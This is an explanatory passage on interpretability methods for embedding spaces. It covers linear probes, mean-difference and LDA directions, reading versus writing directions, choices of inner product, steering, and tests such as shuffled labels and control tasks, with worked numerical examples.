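# Finding meaningful directions in embedding spaces: linear probes, projections and curved perceptual structure

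## Embeddings, directions and maps

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to an input, such as a word, a paragraph, a photograph or a sound. Each list can be thought of as a position in a space with one dimension per number, and inputs that the model treats alike tend to have nearby positions. OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3 returns 3,072 numbers for each text. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) applies this model to colour names and dates. Language models also produce an embedding, called a hidden activation, at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) they process.

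Reading an embedding's coordinates one at a time seldom helps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why for word embeddings. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, every coordinate changes but the model behaves exactly as before. Some layers are an exception because they apply a function to each coordinate separately, which makes single coordinates special. In general, though, any meaning lies in how the points are arranged, so people look for directions along which something they can name increases, such as lightness, sentiment or rainfall.

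### Scores, angles and distances

A direction is a vector of length one. An input's score on it is the dot product of the embedding and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The embedding (3, 4) scores 3 on the direction (1, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The score is how far the point lies along the direction, and anything at right angles to the direction does not affect it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) use a score above some threshold to indicate that a property is present, and the size of the score to measure the property's strength. Both uses assume that the rest of the embedding is roughly perpendicular to the direction, since any part that is not perpendicular changes the score.

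Because of this leakage, the vector that best extracts a property (its reading direction) can differ from the vector along which the embedding moves when the property changes (its writing direction). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two mathematically in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose that being about cats adds (1, 0) to a text's embedding and being cheerful adds (1, 1). A dot product with (1, 0) gives 1 for either property, so it can't tell them apart. A dot product with (1, −1) gives 1 for cats and 0 for cheerfulness. So the writing direction for cats is (1, 0), while the reading direction is (1, −1) scaled to length one, 45 degrees away.

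Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are the usual measures for comparing two embeddings. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), and depends only on the angle between the vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, and its square is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, so it also depends on their lengths. The two measures can rank neighbours in opposite orders. The point (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with (10, 0) and 0 with (0, 1), but it is 9 away from (10, 0) and only 1.41 from (0, 1). *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) explains that if every embedding has length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

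Bouhsine was replying to a 2024 paper by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, which showed that cosines in some recommender systems are arbitrary. These systems predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling the first coordinate of every item and halving it for every user leaves every prediction unchanged. But items at (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Bouhsine proposes holding the embeddings at length one during training, which rules out this stretching as long as the items are varied enough. Rescaling them to length one after training does not correct the angles.

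Cosine also does worse when a few directions hold most of the variance, a condition known as anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen measures on nineteen text encoders. For the ten encoders with well-spread embeddings, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 in rank correlation with the reference labels. For the nine anisotropic encoders, the margin was 0.055, and the best measures were those that stop a few large coordinates from dominating the result. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's lost performance. Most embedding models deployed for search are in the well-spread group, where cosine is a safe default.

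### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Looking for directions makes sense only if models represent at least some concepts as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised, every property has a fixed vector, and an input's embedding is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the input has that property. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a model uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

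Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was never among the "some" it covers. They prefer to test one concept at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset. The result can depend on which concept is chosen. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that, in a model trained on Othello games, linear classifiers could tell white discs from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers instead distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

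A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by adding together contributions along nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

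Five directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane illustrate the effect of the interference. When one feature is active at strength 1, the two neighbouring directions each score 0.31 and the other two each score −0.81, and a threshold easily removes these false readings. But when two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, each scores 0.19, while the inactive feature between them scores 0.62.

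Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference. If at most k features are active at once, and no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Garg and colleagues used this to prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read any of m features with a linear score, and that nearly as many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of stored features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions.

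### Manifolds

The values of some concepts form a loop rather than a line. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and the days of the week repeat. A smooth curve or surface in the embedding space on which a concept's values lie is called a manifold. Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that embeddings change continuously with the value and that no two values share a point. Under these assumptions, the embeddings keep the shape of the set of values, though it may be bent or stretched, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a closed loop. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found that the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a winding curve, nearly in calendar order (rank correlation above 0.99).

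Years would fit on a straight line, so the winding needs an explanation. Modell and colleagues suggest that it lets later layers compute more with linear operations. For example, if a model stores a value z as the point (z, z²), a linear score can read z from the first axis or its square from the second. No linear score can produce the square from z alone.

Bending also makes the straight-line distance between two points on a curve shorter than the distance along it. Opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the circumference. Modell and colleagues proved that distances along the manifold are proportional to distances in the concept if, for close values, cosine similarity falls with the squared difference between them in the same way everywhere on the manifold.

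A curved representation can still be consistent with the idea of linear representation. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separated two claims that the original wording had combined. The first is that each concept is one-dimensional, and the second is that contributions add up and scale with intensity. A loop for hue can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first. The hue determines a point on the loop, its intensity scales the vector to that point, and the other concepts add their own contributions.

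### What people do with a space

**Fitting a direction to labels** requires embeddings and a label for each input, such as whether a review is positive or how much rain falls on the place in a satellite image. The direction comes from a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the label from the embedding. This tests whether a linear score can recover a property that someone has already thought of. As Lee and colleagues stress, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. Researchers test that by steering, which means changing the embedding inside the model, usually by adding a vector, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

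**Extracting axes without labels** requires only a large collection of embeddings. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the embeddings vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them. These methods help find how the inputs differ when nobody has a list of properties to check. Someone then has to name each axis by looking at which inputs score high on it.

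**Drawing a map** can require even less, since a dissimilarity for each pair of items is enough. A map is a picture in two or three dimensions that shows which items are close together and what shape they form as a whole. The oldest of the common methods, multidimensional scaling, places the points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, illustrate it with judgements that the psychologist Gösta Ekman collected from 31 people, who rated how similar 14 colours looked. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, violet (434 nanometres) and red (674) averaged 0.84, while violet and a green at 555 averaged 0.96, although the green is closer to violet in wavelength. With these ratings, the method bends the spectrum into a circle. Rotating the picture changes none of the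 distances, so its horizontal and vertical axes mean nothing by themselves.

### History

The earliest maps were of human judgements. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* traces the recovery of perceptual dimensions from similarity data to work by Richardson in 1938. Ekman published his colour data in 1954, and Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a computer program that could reconstruct a map from little more than the rank order of the dissimilarities. Directions became famous with word embeddings, when Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lies closest to "Queen". Such arithmetic proved unreliable. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.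 Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probing and found that linear classifiers separate the classes better at deeper layers. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 2 new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Interest in curved representations grew after Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, described circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the number of characters in a line of text lies on a twisting curve that occupies six dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a model's output changes smoothly as its embedding moves along the curve for temperature or colour. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language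 models*, decoded a spherical map of the night sky from most of the large open models they examined, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

### A toy colour space

Embeddings with thousands of dimensions are hard to check by hand, so a small invented one is useful. Suppose that a model gives each colour swatch the embedding

x = (3t, cos h, sin h, 0.5L)

where t is the swatch's texture, h its hue as an angle, and L its lightness. Texture and lightness both have variance 1, hues are spread evenly round the circle, and all three are independent, so that knowing one of them says nothing about the others. A swatch with t = 1, h = 90° and L = −2 has the embedding (3, 0, 1, −1). Texture and lightness each have a straight direction of their own, texture at three times its natural scale and lightness at half. Hue has a manifold, the circle of radius 1 in the second and third coordinates.

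## Fitting a direction from labelled examples

In the toy colour space, we know from the formula that lightness lies along the fourth coordinate. Nobody has such a formula for a real model, so we have to estimate the direction from examples labelled with their lightness. The usual procedure is to choose where in the model to take the embeddings, centre and scale them, collect contrasting examples, set some aside for testing, fit a linear formula, and rescale its weight vector to length one. Each step can change the resulting direction.

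### Layer and pooling

Each layer of a model produces its own embedding of the same input. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that in image models, simple properties such as colour and edges tend to appear in early layers and abstract ones closer to the output. In practice, people fit a direction at several layers and keep the layer that does best on held-out examples.

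Language models produce one embedding per token, and many image models produce one per patch, a small square of the picture. Pooling combines these into a single embedding for the whole input. Averaging works well for properties that show throughout the input, such as the language of a text, but it dilutes a property that shows in only one token. If the embedding of one token out of 20 moves by 1 along a direction, the average moves by 0.05. For models that process text from left to right, many people use the last token's embedding instead, because it is the only one that can depend on the entire text.

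Some places inside a model are poor choices for fitting a direction, such as the "query" and "key" vectors in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Attention takes dot products between queries and keys. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the transposed inverse doesn't change these dot products or the model's behaviour, but it can change the angles between keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that such angles are a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes. The main embedding that passes from layer to layer does not have this particular problem.

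### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the average training embedding from every embedding. This doesn't change the difference between two class averages, and a probe with a constant term adjusts for it. Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because its values are large. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training examples alone, or information about the test examples leaks into the fit.

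A direction fitted on scaled embeddings needs converting before use on the original ones, and the conversion is different for probe weights and for differences between class averages. Suppose scaling divides a coordinate by its standard deviation of 10, so the original values are ten times larger. A difference of 2 between the class averages on the scaled coordinate becomes 2 × 10 = 20 on the original. A probe weight of 2 becomes 2/10 = 0.2, because the score must stay the same.

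### Contrasting examples

Suppose someone wants the lightness direction in the toy space and compares light swatches (L = 1) with dark ones (L = −1). The light swatches also happen to be rougher, with an average texture of 0.5 against −0.5 for the dark ones. The two average embeddings then differ by 1 in the lightness coordinate and by 3 in the texture coordinate. The resulting direction is 72 degrees away from lightness and mostly measures texture.

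Matched pairs prevent this because, if the two swatches in each pair share their hue and texture, every pair differs by exactly (0, 0, 0, 1). Pairs also reduce the number of examples needed. With 100 light and 100 dark unpaired swatches whose textures vary independently of lightness, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.42 in the texture coordinate, compared with a true difference of 1 in lightness.

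In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to find directions for 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2, with between 4 and 63 pairs per concept. They computed each direction from all the pairs except one and projected the remaining pair onto it. For every concept except the one linking things to their parts ("bus" and "seats"), the left-out pairs aligned with the direction far better than random pairs of words did. Clean pairs can be hard to find. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, and its token for the French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary".

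Photographs of people seldom come in matched pairs. The blog post *Feature steering and control vectors* describes a probe for eyeglasses trained on equal numbers of celebrity photographs with and without glasses. Equal numbers stop a probe from gaining accuracy by always guessing the more common label, but they don't balance age or sex between the two groups.

Regression can sometimes correct for an imbalance that the mean difference can't. In the sample of rough light swatches, L is exactly twice the fourth coordinate, so a regression that predicts L gives that coordinate a weight of 2 and texture a weight of 0. This works because texture and lightness don't coincide perfectly in the sample and the embedding records both. If all the light swatches had a texture of 0.5 and all the dark ones −0.5, no method could separate the two properties.

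### Splitting by group

A probe needs a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing the layer and settings, and a test set for measuring accuracy. Splitting the examples at random is misleading when they come in groups, such as photographs of the same person, sentences from the same template or neighbouring tiles of a satellite image. Examples in a group resemble each other in many ways besides the label, so if a group is split between the training and test sets, the probe can score well on the test set by recognising the group.

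The remedy is to keep all examples from the same person, template, document or region on the same side of the split, along with both members of any matched pair. This tests whether the direction works for new groups from the same dataset. Testing on different datasets and with deliberately meaningless labels is stricter.

### Four formulas

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average embeddings of the examples with and without the property. The mean difference is

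w = μ₊ − μ₋

Subtracting the mean embedding of examples without a property from the mean embedding of examples with it gives a direction. This direction estimates how the embedding moves when the property appears, provided nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. The method has no settings to tune and works with few examples, so it is a good first choice for steering. It can be a poor classifier because it doesn't account for how the embeddings vary within each group.

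Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes that variation into account. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together among examples with the same label. LDA finds the direction that separates the group averages most, relative to the spread within the groups. If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier can do better. The drawback is that Σ has about 4.7 million distinct entries for an embedding of 3,072 numbers. LDA therefore suits short embeddings or very large samples.

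Logistic regression models the probability of the property directly:

P(property | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so w estimates how the log odds of the property change as the embedding changes. Under LDA's assumptions, logistic regression and LDA approach the same direction as the sample grows. Logistic regression is preferable when the groups are far from Gaussian or when the user needs probabilities.

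Ridge regression predicts a number y, such as millimetres of rain. It minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on long weight vectors, λ‖w‖², and its solution is

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ k

Here C is the covariance matrix of all the training embeddings, k lists the covariance of each coordinate with y, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights estimate how the best linear prediction of y changes with the embedding. Ridge is the natural choice for continuous labels, though a circular label such as hue needs more than one direction. Ridge also works with labels of +1 and −1, in which case setting λ = 0 gives the same direction as LDA.

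### Normalising the weights

Dividing w by its length gives a direction, u = w/‖w‖. This doesn't change how the inputs rank, but the threshold must be divided by the same length. For example, a probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 detects the property when 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 10, which is the same as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 2. Converting the scores back to millimetres of rain also requires the original length.

A unit direction also doesn't specify how far to move an embedding when steering. One solution, which Yao and colleagues describe from earlier work on truthfulness, is to multiply the direction by the standard deviation of the embeddings along it. A step of 2 then moves the embedding by two standard deviations, whatever the layer's scale.

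### A coordinate that only cancels noise

The formulas can disagree widely even with unlimited data. Consider an embedding with two coordinates:

x₁ = c + n + e₁

x₂ = n + e₂

The property c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise n has variance 1 and enters both coordinates, while e₁ and e₂ are separate errors, each with variance 0.01. n, e₁ and e₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, and all four variables are independent.

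The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along (1, 0). The score on this direction is x₁, which is c plus noise of variance 1.01. Its sign matches c 84% of the time.

LDA also uses the covariance within the groups. Each coordinate has a variance of 1.01 and their covariance is 1, so

Σ = [1.01, 1; 1, 1.01] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.0201) × [1.01, −1; −1, 1.01]

with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (1, 0) gives a vector proportional to (1.01, −1), about 45 degrees away from the mean difference. The score on it is

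1.01x₁ − x₂ = 1.01c + 0.01n + 1.01e₁ − e₂

Almost all of n is gone. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with a signal of 1.01, so the probe makes less than one error per trillion examples.

The second coordinate, x₂, has the same distribution whether c is +1 or −1, so a probe trained on x₂ alone would do no better than chance. But the weight on x₂ is nearly as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, because x₂ measures n, which the probe can then subtract from x₁. The probe subtracts 0.99x₂ rather than all of x₂ because x₂ contains a small error of its own.

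*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as the shared noise. A sensor that records only the heartbeat receives a large weight, so a surgeon who read the weights as a map of where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place. In the paper's second example, the first coordinate contains the signal and has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The second contains no signal and has a correlation of only 0.04, but it gets twice the weight. Combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92.

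### Regularisation

Ridge regression penalises large weights, but cancelling noise requires large weights of opposite sign. In the two-coordinate example, the ridge weights are proportional to (1.01 + λ, −1), so increasing the penalty strength λ turns the probe towards the mean difference.

| Penalty λ | Weights proportional to | Angle from (1, 0) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.01, −1) | 44.7° | almost 100% |
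| 1 | (2.01, −1) | 26.5° | 97.4% |
| 10 | (11.01, −1) | 5.2° | 86.3% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 84.0% |

The effect of a given penalty depends on the units. If the second coordinate's values were ten times as large, a weight one tenth the size would contribute the same amount to the score and incur a much smaller penalty. With λ = 1, the probe would then be equivalent to (1.02, −1) in the original units and would cancel nearly all the noise. Scaling therefore matters most for regularised probes. Yao and colleagues point out that, in general, a penalty on the squared length makes the result depend on the chosen coordinates, whereas an unpenalised fit gives the same scores in any coordinates.

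A penalty is needed when the embedding has more dimensions than there are examples. For the two examples (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), with labels 1 and −1, the weights (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, −7) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) all fit perfectly, but they give a new embedding (0, 0, 1) scores of 5, −7 and 0. Ridge with a very small penalty gives approximately the shortest weight vector that fits perfectly, (0.5, 0.5, 0). This puts no weight on the third coordinate, along which the examples don't vary.

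Ridge weights are a weighted sum of the centred training embeddings, so with 200 examples and 3,072 dimensions, the direction must lie in a subspace of at most 199 dimensions. The probe can't detect signal or cancel noise outside that subspace. With so few examples relative to dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit random labels perfectly, so a perfect training score is not evidence that it has found a real signal. The ridge penalty should be chosen by comparing performance on held-out groups.

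LDA and logistic regression also need regularization. With too few examples, Σ has no inverse, so LDA usually blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix. Logistic regression has no finite solution when a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, because scaling up the separating weights always makes the labels more probable. A penalty on the length of the weights prevents this. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier weights depend on the strength of the penalty and on the random seed, particularly when data are scarce. The mean difference avoids this dependence because it uses neither a penalty nor a random seed.

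A direction that is a weighted sum of examples can also be easier to inspect than a list of thousands of weights. Leask and Al Moubayed decomposed probe directions into sums of as few as 10 embeddings without losing performance. Their version of a probe doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and they used it to show that a simple transformation of part of the space sometimes partly explains why a probe fails to carry over from a language model to a fine-tuned copy.

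### Reading and writing directions

In the noise-cancelling example, the reading direction for c is (1.01, −1), up to scale, and the writing direction is (1, 0), because raising c by 1 adds (1, 0) to the embedding. Classifying inputs or monitoring a model requires the reading direction, while steering a model or testing how its output depends on a property requires the writing direction.

Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a later part of the model computes x₁ + 2x₂. Raising c by 1 raises this output by 1, but a step of length 1 along the reading direction adds (0.71, −0.70) to the embedding, which changes the output by 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.70. Someone who steered with the probe's weights would wrongly conclude that the property lowers the output.

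Haufe and colleagues derived a correction that turns a reading direction into a writing direction. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

a = Cw / (w · Cw)

The denominator is the variance of the scores, and it affects only the length of a. Each entry of a is the slope from a regression of one coordinate on the score, so it describes how far that coordinate moves when the score rises by 1. In the example, c adds 1 to the variance of x₁, which gives C = [2.01, 1; 1, 1.01]. With w = (1.01, −1),

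Cw = (2.01 × 1.01 − 1, 1.01 − 1.01) = (1.03, 0)

which points along (1, 0), as it should. The second entry vanishes because the score is uncorrelated with x₂. Only when the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable does the correction leave every direction unchanged, so that the weights can serve as a writing direction as they stand.

For LDA and unpenalised least squares, the correction recovers the direction of the mean difference between the training classes. The least-squares weights are C⁻¹k, so multiplying them by C gives k, which is proportional to the mean difference. Anyone who still has the labelled examples can therefore compute this difference directly, without fitting a probe. The correction is more useful when only the weights and some unlabelled embeddings are available, or when a method extracts several factors at once.

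With a penalised probe, the correction is only approximate. It turns the ridge weights for λ = 1, (2.01, −1), into (3.04, 1.00), which is 18 degrees away from (1, 0). The error remains because this probe's score still contains some of n, and the correction picks up everything that correlates with the score. The correction also cannot repair a biased sample, so for the rough light swatches it would return a mixture of lightness and texture.

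Brain researchers now use the correction routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and interprets only the size of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the labels are coded. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of brain scans and leaves out the denominator.

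Pahde and colleagues tested the same distinction in image models. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped parts of synthetic birds. They had each image with and without the change, so they could measure how the change moved the embedding. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the mean difference was closer to this movement than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, were. The classifier separated the two groups of images better. For the timestamps, many of the coordinates with the largest classifier weights responded to unrelated features. Scaling the coordinates brought the classifier's weights closer to the true movement, but the mean difference was still closer.

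A reading direction can still work for steering if it is close enough to the steering direction. *Feature steering and control vectors* adds the unit weight vector of the eyeglasses probe to the embedding of a photograph of someone without glasses, then searches for the most similar photographs. After a step of length 1, some of the results wear glasses, and after a step of 2 they consistently do. After a step of 3, glasses dominate and the results resemble the original person less. These are large changes. If the original embedding has length 1 and is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, steps of 1, 2 and 3 rotate it by 45, 63 and 72 degrees. The loss of resemblance could therefore come from the size of the step as well as from other properties mixed into the direction.

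### Learning the two directions together

When several properties are involved, the reading direction for each one depends on the writing directions of all of them. In the earlier example of cats and cheerfulness, the writing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) correspond to the reading vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with the other. If the writing vectors are the columns of a square matrix, the reading vectors are the columns of the transpose of its inverse.

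In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn such pairs in image models without labels. They call the writing direction "encoding" and the reading direction "decoding". Their method trains a set of linear detectors on the embeddings of image patches and encourages each patch to activate only a few of them. Each detector's weights are a decoding direction. They then compute the encoding direction with the formula of Haufe and colleagues, which uses the covariance between the embedding and the detector's score.

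The method has two additions to handle many concepts. First, it calculates each encoding direction only from patches in which the detector finds the concept. A patch that shows a car seldom shows a tree, so over all patches a high score for "car" goes with a low score for "tree", and the covariance would mix the absence of trees into the direction for cars. Second, the method penalises overlap between one concept's decoding direction and another's encoding direction, which pushes their dot product towards 0, as in the example of cats and cheerfulness.

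To link the directions to what the network does, the training also moves the embeddings of an image to a point where every detector is undecided, and rewards directions for which the network's own prediction is undecided there too. On synthetic data with known directions, Doumanoglou and colleagues recovered the true pairs where earlier methods failed. On real image networks, their decoding directions often matched human-labelled concepts substantially better than those of other unsupervised methods. The true encoding directions of these networks are unknown, so the evidence for the estimated ones is less direct and comes from a test based on synthesising inputs that strongly activate a direction.

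### Which dot product to use

The cosine between a probe and a mean difference depends on the units of the coordinates. In the noise-cancelling example it is 0.71. Recording the first coordinate in units a thousand times smaller makes its values a thousand times larger. The mean difference still points along (1, 0), but the best probe becomes proportional to (0.00101, −1). Their cosine falls to 0.001, although the probe's predictions do not change.

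Yao and colleagues explain this by treating a mean difference and a probe as different kinds of object. A mean difference is a displacement between embeddings, while a probe is a rule that turns an embedding into a score. When the coordinates change, the probe's weights change in the opposite way to a displacement. The dot product of a probe with a displacement is the same in all coordinates because it is the change in the score. But measuring the angle between a probe and a displacement, or adding a probe's weights to an embedding, requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. One choice is the ordinary dot product, and another is u · Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length.

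Park and colleagues showed in 2023 that training a language model doesn't single out any of these choices, for the same reason that cosines are arbitrary in some recommender systems. The model predicts the next word from the dot product of the text's embedding with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose that changing a word from male to female adds (1, 0) to its vector, and changing it from English to French adds (1, 1). The dot product of these changes is 1, so they aren't perpendicular. If we subtract each word vector's second coordinate from its first, and add each text embedding's first coordinate to its second, the predictions stay the same but the two changes become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

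They proposed choosing an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary freely of each other, as sex and language can. To estimate it, they assumed that knowing one such concept for a random word in the vocabulary says almost nothing about the other. This narrows the options without leaving only one, and they chose the simplest, in which M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. It links the two kinds of direction for text embeddings. The average difference between paired word vectors gives a reading direction, and multiplying it by M gives a writing direction. (Haufe's formula uses the covariance itself and not its inverse, because it takes the covariance of the embeddings that the probe reads.)

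The writing directions worked as predicted in LLaMA-2. Adding the male-to-female direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king". It also changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". The directions for most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. In LLaMA-2 this was largely true under the ordinary dot product too, but in the smaller model Gemma-2B only the new inner product gave a sensible pattern.

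The perpendicular concepts turned out to be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) repeated a closely related analysis with concepts that should not be perpendicular. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although they are opposites. So were categories made of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and concepts in a model with random, untrained word vectors. The inverse covariance spreads the word vectors evenly in all directions, and random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA-2, their cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.016.

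Some of the remaining pattern may have an equally simple explanation. Under the new inner product, the English-to-French direction overlapped with French-to-German but not with German-to-Spanish. The overlapping pair shares French, which may be enough to produce the overlap. If three word vectors a, b and c were mutually perpendicular and equal in length, b − a and c − b would have a cosine of −0.5 because both contain b. The steering results support the proposal better because they test what the model does.

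Steering with it has a limit, however. It can hold the odds between two chosen words constant while the probabilities of other words change. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore measure the distance between two embeddings by how much the model's output probabilities differ. Under this measure, no single matrix M serves for the whole space. Their method, dual steering, moves in small steps Δx that solve

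Cov(x) Δx = εw

where w holds the probe's weights, ε is a small number, and Cov(x) is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives each word. If this covariance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, a probe with weights (1, 1) produces a step proportional to (0.25, 1). The embedding moves less along the axis on which the likely next words differ more.

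They compared dual steering with simply adding the vector in the language model Gemma-3-4B and the image-and-text model MetaCLIP-2. In one test, they tried to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". Simple addition gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the two forms. When they used simple addition to turn a search for cats into one for dogs, a picture of a cat with a dog temporarily ranked first. Simple addition often did better when the vector was the mean difference between text embeddings, which is already an estimate of a writing direction, but it could still change the ranking of unrelated words.

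The proof that dual steering disturbs other concepts least assumes that the probe remains accurate at every embedding the steering produces. A finite training sample can't guarantee this. The method also applies only at the final layer, where the embedding directly determines the output probabilities. Most steering takes place at earlier layers, and Park and colleagues leave open which geometry is right there.

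## Testing whether a direction means what its label says

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a linear score can extract a label from the embeddings, but not that the model represents the labelled concept. In the toy colour space, a probe can separate the hues within 90 degrees of red from all other hues without error, because cos h is positive for exactly those hues. Another probe can do the same for the half of the circle centred on 127 degrees, or on any other angle. Most of these halves have no name, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one half over another.

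Further tests narrow down what a direction measures. The ones that take the least work should come first, since a direction that fails them is seldom worth steering with.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest test is to shuffle the labels among the examples, fit the probe again and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. Shuffling destroys any link between embedding and label, so accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is using the test labels somewhere, perhaps to choose the layer. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high accuracy can get by chance. With 100 test examples, half from each class, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Choosing the best of 32 layers by test accuracy would give about 60% by chance, if the layers' errors were independent.

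Shuffling doesn't detect a probe that succeeds by memorising items from its training data. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can label them correctly by memorising each word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by randomly assigning each distinct word one of 45 parts of speech and using that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising the one assigned to each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

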